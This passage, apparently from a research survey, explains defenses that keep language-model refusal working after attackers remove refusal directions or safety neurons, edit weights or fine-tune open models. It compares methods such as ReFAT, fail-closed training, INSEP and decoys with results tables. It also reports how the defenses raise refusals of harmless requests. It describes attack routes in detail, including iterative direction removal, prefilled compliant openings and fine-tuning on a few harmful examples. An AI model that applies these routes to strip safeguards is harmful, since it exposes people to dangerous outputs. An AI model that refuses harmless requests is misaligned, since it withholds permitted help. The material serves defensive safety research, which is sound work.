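
Other experiments fit the main conclusion better. When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics training and removed the candidate directions from the result, the model became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. They also found that activations on two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes no more similar to each other than to activations on mathematics problems.

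These results don't rule out a single direction that controls refusal, because of how the comparison works. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the main directions of two sets of activations, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

Suppose ordinary prompts vary along nine directions, and harmful prompts vary along the same nine plus a tenth. The overlap is 9/9, or 100%, even though the tenth direction separates the two groups perfectly. A comparison limited to the directions with the most variation could also miss refusal in a model like OLMo 3, where Reblitz-Richardson found the refusal direction among those with the least variation.

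Ponkshe and colleagues agree that the two findings are compatible. They accept that some directions can strongly affect refusal in a given model, but object to the larger claim that these directions form a subspace that is specific to safety and keeps its role as the model changes.

Other evidence also suggests that the relevant parts shift during training. Gao and colleagues had to keep updating their list of safety-critical neurons because it soon went out of date. *NLSR* (2025) reports that safety-critical neurons differ considerably between regions of a model after fine-tuning.

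This instability is a problem for a developer who wants to preserve safety through later training. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights gave little protection. The instability doesn't hinder an attacker, because the attacker's downloaded copy stays fixed.

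## Training refusal to survive the loss of its main parts

If an attacker can disable refusal by removing one direction or a few thousand neurons, a developer can remove the same parts during training and teach the model to refuse without them. The new refusals must then depend on other parts, which the developer can find and remove in turn. Repeating this process is the usual way to make refusal redundant. Methods differ in what they remove, how often they search again, and whether the parts removed earlier stay disabled.

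### Training with one direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first studied attacks that reword a harmful request or add text to it. In three open models, all four attacks they tested weakened the activations along the refusal direction. Resetting that part of the activations to its usual value for harmful requests largely stopped the attacks from working. Removing the direction during training could therefore simulate many different attacks without the computation needed to run them.

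A method called ReFAT fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. During a random share of the training passes over harmful requests, it removes the refusal direction at every layer. Training shifts this direction, so ReFAT re-estimates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs with the direction left in place.

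Yu and colleagues also trained models on the same data without removing the direction, so the comparison isolates the effect of the removal.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Attack success with direction removed, original model** | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| **Attack success with direction removed, ordinary refusal training** | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| **Attack success with direction removed, ReFAT** | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |
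| **General knowledge, original model** | 65.9% | 58.9% | 52.0% |
| **General knowledge, ordinary refusal training** | 65.0% | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| **General knowledge, ReFAT** | 65.2% | 58.2% | 52.4% |

With the direction removed, the ReFAT version of Llama 3 still tended to open in a friendly, compliant tone, but then refused or explained why the request was harmful. The original model usually followed a similar opening with a harmful answer.

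*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called DeepRefusal. It estimates the direction once, before training, because the researchers found directions updated during training were unstable. It then removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in the recovery training described earlier. The researchers report that DeepRefusal cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

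Neither method prevents refusal from moving to a second direction and depending on it just as heavily. ReFAT would detect the move and start removing the second direction, but it would also stop removing the first, so refusal could move back to the first.

### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training keeps the earlier directions disabled. Each round has three steps:

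1. The developer searches for a direction that controls refusal in the current model. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method.
2. The developer removes this direction and all earlier ones from the activations on harmful requests, at every layer and token.
3. The developer trains the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests under this removal. On 4,700 harmless requests, the developer removes nothing and penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions.

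Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version with the lowest attack success rate on a separate set of 50 harmful requests.

To remove several directions at once, they compute a set of unit vectors at right angles to one another that together cover all the directions found so far. If these vectors are the columns of $Q$, the removal replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - QQ^\top x.$$

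Suppose the first round finds the direction (1, 0, 0) and the second finds (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing both from the activation (5, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1). Removing only the second leaves (2.24, −1.68, 1), which keeps almost half of the original 5 along the first direction. A model trained with only the newest direction removed can therefore keep using the older one.

Coalson and Hong tested how much this matters by training two versions of Llama 3 8B. In each round of training, they removed all the directions found so far from the first version, but only the newest one from the second. They then removed all ten of each version's learned directions. The attack success rate was 1% for the first version and 97% for the second.

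Both versions had learned several directions that affect refusal. In each, adding any one of five directions made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests. But in the second version, refusal declined steadily as the researchers removed more directions, so the remaining ones were not effective backups.

The 1% figure partly reflects the training, which had already removed these directions. A harder test is to remove a direction that an attacker estimates afresh from the finished model. For the fail-closed Llama 3, removing a new difference-in-means direction gave an attack success rate of 0%, and removing one found with the gradient method gave 17%. The rates were 92% and 93% for the original model, and 16% and 37.5% for DeepRefusal. After fail-closed training, neither attack succeeded more than 1.5% of the time on Llama 2 7B or two Gemma 2 models. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out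 of the comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

On harmful requests, only the first five of the ten directions were noticeably active in Llama 3, and the other five stayed near zero, so the model may not have ten working backups. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures.

Resistance to prompt attacks doesn't show whether refusal is redundant. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers, then trains the model to resist. Across five models and six prompt attacks, the average success rate was 2.1% after this training and 1.6% after fail-closed training, a difference that could be due to chance. But when Coalson and Hong removed the difference-in-means direction, the latent adversarial versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B answered more than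 half of the harmful requests.

### Masking neurons instead of directions

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, apply the recipe to neurons and call the result distributed safety alignment. They first score each neuron much as Wei and colleagues scored weights, but they ignore any neuron whose removal should make refusal more likely. If $a$ is the neuron's output and $L$ is the model's loss on a sample refusal, the score is the average of

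$$\max\left(0,\; -a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right).$$

A neuron with an output of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6. With a gradient of +0.3 it scores 0.

The researchers switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons for the whole of training. They also switch off a random 15% of the remaining neurons at each token, a standard technique called dropout, and scale up the others to compensate. With these neurons off, the model learns both to refuse harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones. After training, all the neurons are active again.

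Dropout is there to stop refusal from settling on a new small group of neurons. If neuron $j$ contributes $c_j$ to the model's tendency to refuse, and dropout switches off a share $p$ of neurons, the total contribution varies from one pass to the next with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2.$$

Suppose the total is 10 and $p$ is 0.15. The standard deviation is about 4.2 if one neuron supplies the whole total, and about 0.42 if 100 neurons supply 0.1 each. Spreading refusal therefore makes it more reliable during training and limits how much an attacker can gain by removing any given number of neurons.

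Xie and colleagues tested this on 313 harmful requests. Their strongest pruning attack combined two ways of choosing neurons and removed about 3,700, with a new selection for each model. They compared their method with SN-Tune, which trains only the safety neurons, with ordinary reinforcement learning for safety, and with SafeNeuron, which freezes the safety neurons and trains the rest of the model to build other routes to refusal. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

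| | Original | SN-Tune | Reinforcement learning | SafeNeuron | Distributed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmful requests that succeeded, no attack** | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Succeeded after strongest pruning** | 279 | 273 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| **Succeeded after direction removal** | 299 | 296 | 295 | 295 | 289 |
| **Science questions** | 59.2% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| **School mathematics** | 73.6% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
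| **Harmless XSTest requests refused** | 4.0% | 36.8% | 5.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

On eight other text models, the strongest pruning succeeded on 62 to 273 requests before distributed training and 3 to 37 afterwards.

SN-Tune's own evaluation didn't include tests like pruning, and SN-Tune gave almost no protection against it. But SN-Tune also didn't reduce the number of plain harmful requests that this model answered, so the comparison doesn't show that confining safety training to a few neurons made an otherwise effective safeguard easier to remove.

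Masking and dropout also explain less of the improvement than the table suggests. When Xie and colleagues repeated the training with only one of them or with neither, pruning succeeded on only 21 to 38 requests. Most of the fall from 279 to 9 therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning on their data, which changed about three quarters of the model's parameters.

Better evidence that refusal had spread comes from an attack that repeatedly finds and removes the neurons refusal currently depends on. Weakening refusal to a fixed level required removing 183 neurons in the original Qwen model and 8,004 in the new model. Even after the attack removed 10,191 neurons over three rounds, only 39 of the 313 requests succeeded.

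Yet removing the refusal direction still worked on 289 requests, barely fewer than before. The neurons may all contribute to the same direction, as the attention heads did in OLMo 3. Refusal in the Qwen model was redundant across neurons but not across directions. But after the same training on Llama 3.2 3B, removing the direction worked on only 17 requests, down from 133, so the problem doesn't affect every model.

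### Updating the list of neurons

NeuronGuard is meant for developers who want to strengthen a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for a particular task. Gao and colleagues fit a simple classifier at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They disable the 5% of neurons that most strongly indicate harm, and reselect these neurons every 200 training steps.

The safety training aims to make the model refuse harmful requests both normally and with those neurons disabled, and to keep its predictions on those requests similar in both cases. When the safety and task objectives would push the weights in opposing directions, the method picks one objective at random and removes the part of its update that opposes the other. For example, if the two updates to a pair of weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the method might change the first to (1.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to the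 second.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a sentiment task and then attacked it by removing safety neurons. The attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defense, 22% with SafeNeuron and 4% with NeuronGuard. NeuronGuard updates its list of neurons, and when they chose the neurons with SafeNeuron's fixed method instead, the rate rose from 4% to 29%. An attacker who knew how NeuronGuard worked and removed newly important neurons over five rounds succeeded 9% of the time.

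The protection seems to depend on the third aim, making the model's predictions similar with and without the neurons. Training the model to refuse with the neurons disabled, but without this aim, left the attack with a 78% success rate, compared with 71% for refusal training alone. Resolving conflicts between the objectives also mattered. When the researchers just added the two objectives, the attack succeeded 80% of the time and accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 92% to 59%.

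### Longer and less uniform refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, change the training examples instead of disabling parts of the model. They argue that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and alike. Their extended refusals contain a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, including 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

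After the researchers removed the refusal direction, the retrained Llama 2 7B still refused 92.7% of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 3B 90.9%, and Qwen2.5 1.5B 96.7%. This fits Labunets's finding that more varied refusals are harder to eliminate by removing one direction.

Removing the direction also did more damage than Arditi and colleagues had seen in ordinary models. General knowledge scores fell from 46.4% to 41.8% on Llama 2 and from 59.6% to 54.4% on the smaller Qwen model, but only from 65.0% to 64.5% on the larger one. Extended refusals may therefore have entangled refusal with useful abilities in two of the three models. Alternatively, the attack may have removed the wrong direction, because the direction is usually estimated just before the model's first word, and a model that starts with a neutral overview doesn't have to signal refusal that early.

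### Does spreading refusal lower quality?

ReFAT showed little sign of lowering quality, although making refusal redundant might be expected to, because refusal then takes up more of the model. Yu and colleagues trained models on the same data with and without removing the refusal direction, and general knowledge scores differed by at most 0.2 points. On a test of conversation quality scored out of ten, ReFAT did slightly better than ordinary refusal training on all three models.

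Fail-closed training had little effect on the models' average score across six multiple-choice tests, but it usually made them more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fail-closed | XSTest refused, original | XSTest refused, fail-closed | XSTest refused, DeepRefusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama 2 7B** | 58.5% | 57.9% | 28% | 54% | 40% |
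| **Llama 3 8B** | 61.2% | 61.0% | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 61.2% | 60.3% | 2% | 12% | 66% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 67.5% | 67.1% | 0% | 24% | 38% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 68.4% | 68.0% | 6% | 4% | 28% |

The XSTest figures come from only 50 requests, so one request changes a figure by two points. Coalson and Hong also trained on other XSTest requests, which probably improved the figures. Some of the added refusals may come from safety training in general rather than redundancy, since recovery training, which disables nothing, made Llama 2 refuse 70% of the 50 requests and Llama 3 refuse 74%.

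More redundancy didn't necessarily make the model less useful. On Gemma 2 2B, seven rounds of fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 54.8% to 1.2%, while accuracy and the share of harmless requests answered stayed about the same. This depended on a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. Without the penalty, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless requests. With the strongest penalty tested, it answered 94.5%, and the attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

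These results are evidence that a safeguard doesn't have to be concentrated to keep the loss of output quality small. The kind of quality penalty that may steer ordinary safety training away from useful directions can also limit how much a redundant safeguard reduces quality.

Quality does suffer when training disables too much, or disables parts that ordinary tasks need. Gao and colleagues varied the share of neurons that NeuronGuard disabled while training Llama on the sentiment task:

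| Share of neurons disabled | Neuron attack succeeds | Task accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| **1%** | 10% | 93% |
| **5%** | 4% | 92% |
| **10%** | 1% | 92% |
| **20%** | 0% | 88% |
| **25%** | 0% | 84% |

The task has two possible answers, so a fall from 93% to 84% removes about a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing. At the standard 5% setting, NeuronGuard lowered scores by one to seven points across four tasks and three models, with the largest drop on school mathematics. Gao and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests the models wrongly refused.

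When Coalson and Hong used difference-in-means directions throughout fail-closed training, accuracy on Gemma 2 2B was about 5% lower than with the gradient method. They suggest that these simpler estimates overlap with useful concepts, so removing them also disrupts those concepts.

The apparent gains in quality from distributed safety alignment also depend on the number of neurons masked. With 8,000 masked, Qwen's score on science questions rose from 59.2% to 62.6%. With 1,000, 3,000, 15,000 or 20,000 masked, it fell to between 55% and 56%. Masking 1,000 neurons stopped the strongest pruning attack completely, but the model answered only 32.5% of ordinary requests. Xie and colleagues chose 8,000 because it gave the best balance in these same tests, so the reported scores probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

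### Attacks that the training did not cover

Most of these results come from the people who designed the defenses, and Brugere and colleagues list how each earlier defense's paper chose its test attacks. That choice can hide a weakness, as the direction-removal result for distributed safety alignment shows. None of the six attacks in NeuronGuard's main tests removes a refusal direction. Coalson and Hong tested removing both directions and neurons, and fail-closed training made both harder.

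The models are also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason before answering, and they warn that refusal may work differently in them.

Removing a direction during training also doesn't simulate every prompt attack. Llama 3 trained with ReFAT still failed on some prompts that pushed it into another language or very informal English. Yu and colleagues had estimated the refusal direction from more ordinary requests than these, and they recommend using a more varied set. Fail-closed Gemma 2 9B still gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests whose wording an attacker had disguised, compared with 82% for the original model.

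Fail-closed training worked less well when Coalson and Hong started each model's answer with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant reply. Averaged over five models, it reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama 3 8B, which had kept refusing almost every request with all ten directions removed, gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time.

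A likely reason is that fail-closed training uses complete refusals, so it trains the model to refuse without its usual directions but not to refuse after it has begun to comply. That doesn't explain why the Gemma and Qwen models resisted. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need separate training on harmful openings.

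## Making the refusal direction hard to estimate

If a model still refuses after an attacker removes the difference between the averages, either redundancy kept it refusing after the right direction was removed, or concealment led the attacker to remove the wrong one. Testing only whether the model still refuses can't distinguish the two.

### Separability along the refusal direction

INSEP, the concealment method of Brugere and colleagues, reduces the separability of harmful and harmless requests along the estimated refusal direction $r$. If $r$ has length 1 and $p = x \cdot r$ for an activation $x$, separability is

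$$d = \frac{(\text{mean of } p \text{ on harmful} - \text{mean of } p \text{ on harmless})^2}{\text{variance on harmful} + \text{variance on harmless}}.$$

If the means are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 1, separability is 16/2 = 8, and the groups barely overlap. If the means are 0.5 apart, it is 0.25/2 = 0.125, and the groups overlap almost completely. Dividing by the variances prevents the model from lowering separability just by shrinking its activations. Halving every activation would reduce the gap from 4 to 2 and each variance from 1 to 0.25, so separability would still be 8.

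A smaller gap also makes the attacker's estimate noisier. Suppose each activation contains 1,000 other numbers unrelated to refusal, each with a variance of 1, and the attacker averages 300 prompts of each kind. By chance, the two averages will differ by about 0.08 in each of those numbers, and together these differences form a vector about 2.6 long. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true direction is then 0.84 if the real gap is 4, but only 0.19 if the gap is 0.5.

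But the attacker can average more prompts. With 30,000 of each kind, the similarity for the smaller gap rises to 0.89. A defense that only shrank the gap would give little protection, so refusal also has to stop depending on that direction.

### Training the overlap without losing refusal

The easiest way to make the two groups overlap is to make the model treat every request alike, which would also stop it from refusing only the harmful ones. INSEP therefore combines separability with three other terms:

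$$\text{loss} = 4\,\frac{d}{d_0} + 4R + 2C + 2P.$$

Here $d_0$ is the separability before training. $R$ is the loss on the original model's own refusals of harmful requests, and $C$ is the loss on its own answers to harmless ones. $P$ is the loss on refusals that follow a compliant opening, as in the recovery training described earlier. Together, these terms train the model to keep its behavior while changing how its activations represent the decision to refuse.

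Each step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The method selects the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, estimates the direction again, and reduces separability at the layer where it is highest. Training takes 150 steps and changes the weights only through a rank-32 update.

Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 7B without parts of the method. They scored harm from 0 to 1 using a classifier that rates how far the model complied with a harmful request. Of the two attacks, one removed the difference-in-means direction, and the other searched automatically for the most effective way to remove a direction.

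| Qwen2.5 7B | Harm after direction removal | Harm after automated search | Coherent replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Original model** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
| **INSEP** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 100% |
| **INSEP without separability** | 0.43 | 0.38 | 100% |
| **INSEP without the harmless answers ($C$)** | 0.03 | 0.06 | 59% |

The third row leaves out both the separability term and the selection of prompts by separability. At least half of the reduction in harm remained, so much of INSEP's benefit seems to come from further training on refusals and ordinary answers. The last row has the lowest harm, but about four in ten of that model's replies were incoherent.

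### What a different comparison finds

At one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP reduced the squared distance between the two averages from 5.06 to 0.05. In the original model, a randomly chosen harmful request lay further along the estimated direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance.

A comparison that takes variance into account can still tell the two groups apart. Suppose harmful requests average 0.5 higher than harmless ones in one number, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a second number they average only 0.1 higher, but each group's standard deviation is 0.01. Subtracting the averages gives (0.5, 0.1), which points mostly along the first number. Separability is about 0.14 in that direction, compared with 50 along the second number alone.

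Brugere and colleagues found such a direction in the defended Llama model, and it ranked the two groups correctly 99.9% of the time. But removing it left harm at 0.04, about the same as removing the difference in means. In the original model, removing the corresponding directions had raised harm to 0.40 and 0.54. The second direction already separated the groups at the first layer, before the model could have done much processing, so it probably tracks what the prompts are about. An attacker can therefore find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly without finding the one that refusal depends on.

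Noise in the estimate doesn't seem to explain most of the protection. Directions estimated from separate sets of 300 prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the defended model, compared with 0.99 in the original. Different attackers would therefore find roughly the same direction, but removing it no longer stops most refusals. This suggests that INSEP moved refusal rather than just adding noise. Refusal could now depend on several directions or on a single one that this comparison misses.

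INSEP normally reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt, so attackers can recover some of the signal from other tokens. When they could choose among the last five tokens, their best attack raised harm to 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

### Replacing the refusal signal with random aliases

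*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits the model's weights directly instead of retraining it. Its method, AMRA, finds the main directions that distinguish harmful from harmless requests in a layer's output and replaces each with a random vector, or alias. It then corrects the later layers to respond to each alias as they did to the original direction.

If $y$ is a layer's output, $r$ the original direction and $a$ its alias, the edited layer produces

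$$y' = y + (r \cdot y)(a - r).$$

Suppose the output is (3, 2, 0), the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0) and the alias is (0, 0, 1). The edited output is (0, 2, 3). A later layer that read the first number must now read the third, and the model should refuse as before. But if ordinary requests also use the third number, the two signals will mix. Real aliases are random vectors that overlap with many useful directions, and the corrections are only approximate, so the model will probably lose some quality.

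In the same example, an attacker could find the alias by estimating the direction again in the edited model. If the edited layer produces (0, 2, 3) on average for harmful requests and (0, 2, 0) for harmless ones, subtracting the averages gives (0, 0, 3), which is the alias. The attacker could then remove it instead of the original direction. Truong tested this kind of attack and found that the edited model still had some protection, perhaps because different layers use different aliases while the attack removes the same direction everywhere.

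### When low harm means a broken model

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP, AMRA and five other defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier sections discussed three of those five (ReFAT, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training). The other two were ART, which trains a model to withstand a simulated removal of the refusal direction, and Booster, which was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks in the comparison removed refusal by editing the weights, and the fifth began the model's reply with compliant text.

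Because gibberish, evasive replies and blanket refusals all earn low harm scores, the main comparison used a composite score:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \text{knowledge retained}.$$

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed, directness is the share that answer the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Knowledge retained is the model's score on a general knowledge test divided by the original model's score, capped at 1.

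On Gemma 2 2B, AMRA had the lowest harm, at 0.007, but only 17% of the model's replies answered the question, and the model retained 49% of its knowledge score. AMRA's composite score was therefore $0.993 \times 0.17 \times 0.49 \approx 0.083$, the lowest of any defense on that model. Latent adversarial training reduced harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless requests that sounded risky.

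The table gives averages over the models. The last column shows the composite recalculated using only the attack that did the most harm to each defended model.

| | Average harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **INSEP** | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| **Circuit breakers** | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| **ART** | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| **Latent adversarial training** | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
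| **Booster** | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| **No defense** | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| **ReFAT** | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| **AMRA** | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

AMRA had the second-lowest harm but the lowest average composite. Its figures cover seven models because it could not run on Phi-4, which combines some of the weights that AMRA edits separately.

INSEP itself lowered quality on some models. General knowledge scores fell by 3 to 4 points on Mistral 7B and on the three models with 13 or 14 billion parameters, but stayed the same or rose on the other four. On Phi-4, the rate of wrongly refused requests rose from 10% to 22%. Mistral was also the hardest to protect, and INSEP left its harm at 0.23 to 0.37, depending on the attack.

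This comparison comes from the paper that introduced INSEP, and ReFAT, ART and AMRA had to be rebuilt for it from published descriptions. ReFAT did worse than no defense on average harm, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' original results. A search over 100 combinations of settings on Qwen2.5 7B raised AMRA's composite score from 0.416 to 0.743 and that of circuit breakers from 0.459 to 0.763. INSEP still scored higher, at 0.864 with its standard settings, but the gaps in the table probably overstate its advantage over well-tuned alternatives.

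AMRA did better in Truong's own tests, at least on Llama 3 8B. Those tests used a score that is higher when the model is more likely to refuse.

| | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, AMRA | Gemma 2 9B, original | Gemma 2 9B, AMRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Refusal score, no attack** | 10.0 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| **Refusal score, direction removed** | 5.7 | 7.8 | −16.0 | −1.3 |
| **School mathematics (GSM8K)** | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.562 | 0.336 |
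| **General knowledge (MMLU)** | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.741 | 0.693 |

On Llama, AMRA kept about half of the refusal score that the attack would otherwise have removed, with little loss of ability. On Gemma, it blocked more of the attack's effect but lowered the model's mathematics score by two fifths. Truong attributes this damage to replacing four directions in each edited matrix on Gemma, compared with one on Llama. Both sets of tests therefore show that AMRA can badly damage a Gemma model.

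### Decoy signals

A defender can also leave the refusal signal where it is and add a larger decoy, hoping the attacker will remove mainly the decoy. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) repurposes a few neurons to detect the refusal signal and write a decoy at right angles to it. If the real gap between the averages is 3 and the decoy adds a gap of 12, the attacker's estimate is (3, 12), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the decoy but only 0.24 with the refusal direction.

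The decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so a fixed rotation of the activations can't undo it. Muhamed and colleagues found that simpler linear disguises failed once the attacker re-estimated the refusal direction. When the disguise was a rotation of that direction, for example, attacks succeeded 68% of the time. This is consistent with the AMRA example, where the attacker could find the alias by repeating the subtraction.

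On Llama 3 8B, decoys reduced the success rate of standard direction removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one GPU. The model's general knowledge score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and it answered 91.6% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 94.8%.

The decoys were much weaker against an attacker who repeated the search. After removing one direction, this attacker estimated another with the first still removed, and continued for up to eight rounds. The attack's success rate against the decoys reached 65%. The best trained defense in the same test did only slightly better, holding the rate to 58%, and the rate against ReFAT was 60%. Repeated removal also lowered the decoy model's conversation score from 7.4 out of ten before the attack to 5.8 after eight rounds.

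Whether it is better to spread the decoy over several directions depends on how many directions the attacker will remove. A total strength of 12 can produce one decoy of strength 12 or four of strength 6, because the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Moving from one group of decoy neurons to four raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 27% when the attacker removed one direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the attacker removed 16.

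An automated search over weight edits succeeded 18% of the time against the decoys, compared with 1.3% against the best trained defense. Muhamed and colleagues suggest this is because training can entangle refusal with other functions across many parameters, while direct edits to a few neurons are easier to locate. They had chosen the neurons that contributed least to the model's output, partly to protect quality, so this defense is itself concentrated where edits do little harm to the model.

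*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of adjacent layers. The first layer adds a false signal that hides the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the second repairs the activations so that the model behaves normally. After an automated search for the most damaging edit, four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models refused an average of 71.75% of harmful requests with the defense, compared with 16.25% without it. Average scores on general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed, although the smallest model's instruction-following score fell by about four points.

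Those attack results apply to edits that keep the model's ordinary output close to the original. With a much looser limit on how much that output could change, the defended models refused 54% of harmful requests. The search estimated directions only by subtracting averages, and the developers say they did not test other estimators.

### An attacker who adapts to the defense

Brugere and colleagues let the attacker re-estimate the direction in the defended model, and INSEP also withstood an attack that removes several directions at once. But most of the attacker's prompts came from the same collections as INSEP's training data. In a check on Llama 3.2 1B with unrelated prompts, the estimated direction distinguished the groups slightly better than before, but removing it still left harm at only 0.03.

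They did not test an attacker who optimises the direction against the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method, for example, looks for directions that change whether the model refuses, so it may still work when the averages overlap. It was more effective against the fail-closed version of Llama 3 than removing the difference in means. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a warning that durability tests can be misleading unless researchers derive each attack afresh against the defended model. Such a test of INSEP would also help show whether refusal has become redundant or has only moved.

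Corrupting the estimate also wouldn't necessarily stop an attack that doesn't use one, such as the weight-adjustment method that Young tested.

Random placement in the image-watermark game relied on a secret, which a defender can't keep when the model's weights are open. AMRA also chooses its aliases at random, but the released model has to contain the corrections that let later layers read them. It also has to contain any decoys and the neurons that produce them. An attacker may need a long search to work out what these parts do, but has unlimited time and can test every guess on a private copy.

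An attacker with an undefended copy of the model doesn't need even that search. Truong says developers must apply AMRA before they first release a model, because an attacker with the original can remove its refusal in the usual way. Muhamed and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker has no copy from before the defense. Redundant safeguards in open models have the same limitation. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in these experiments were already public without the defenses, so the methods can protect future releases but not those models.

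## Retraining that removes a safeguard without locating it

Redundancy and concealment make it harder to find and remove the parts of a model that cause refusal. An attacker who has the weights can skip that search and fine-tune the model, which requires only a set of examples. Qi and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and it then answered most harmful requests.

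### When the training data is harmless

Safety can also erode without an attack. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, either by training all the weights or by using a low-rank update.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | Qwen2.5 7B, harmful requests answered | Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge |
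|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Before fine-tuning** | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| **100 examples, all weights** | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| **100 examples, low-rank** | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| **5,000 examples, all weights** | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| **5,000 examples, low-rank** | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Guessing scores 25% on the general knowledge test. Training all of Llama's weights on 100 examples therefore removed almost a third of its advantage over guessing, and 5,000 examples removed nearly all of it. Because training this heavy damages much more than safety, Qwen is better evidence that safety is unusually fragile. Training on 100 examples removed less than a tenth of Qwen's advantage but made it answer most harmful requests. With low-rank updates, 100 examples did not reduce either model's safety, so the loss of safety depends on how training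 changes the weights as well as on the data.

### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If safety depends on a small share of the weights, a developer might protect it by keeping those weights fixed during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. They froze the weights that scored highest for safety, trained the rest on Alpaca examples, and measured how many harmful requests the model then answered.

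| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **None** | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| **29%** | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| **48%** | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| **67%** | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped noticeably only when the model was retrained on 10 examples. With 100 examples, the model lost nearly all its safety even when two thirds of its weights were frozen, although removing less than 3% of the weights had been enough to disable refusal in the same model.

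Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the existing safety mechanism. The toy layer from the first section shows how this could happen. After the developer's change, the layer's weights are (2, 2), a harmful request scores 14, and the model refuses anything above 12. Suppose the developer freezes the second weight, which carries the safeguard, but training raises the threshold to 15. The model then answers the harmful request. Ordinary requests score at most 10, so they get the same answers as before.

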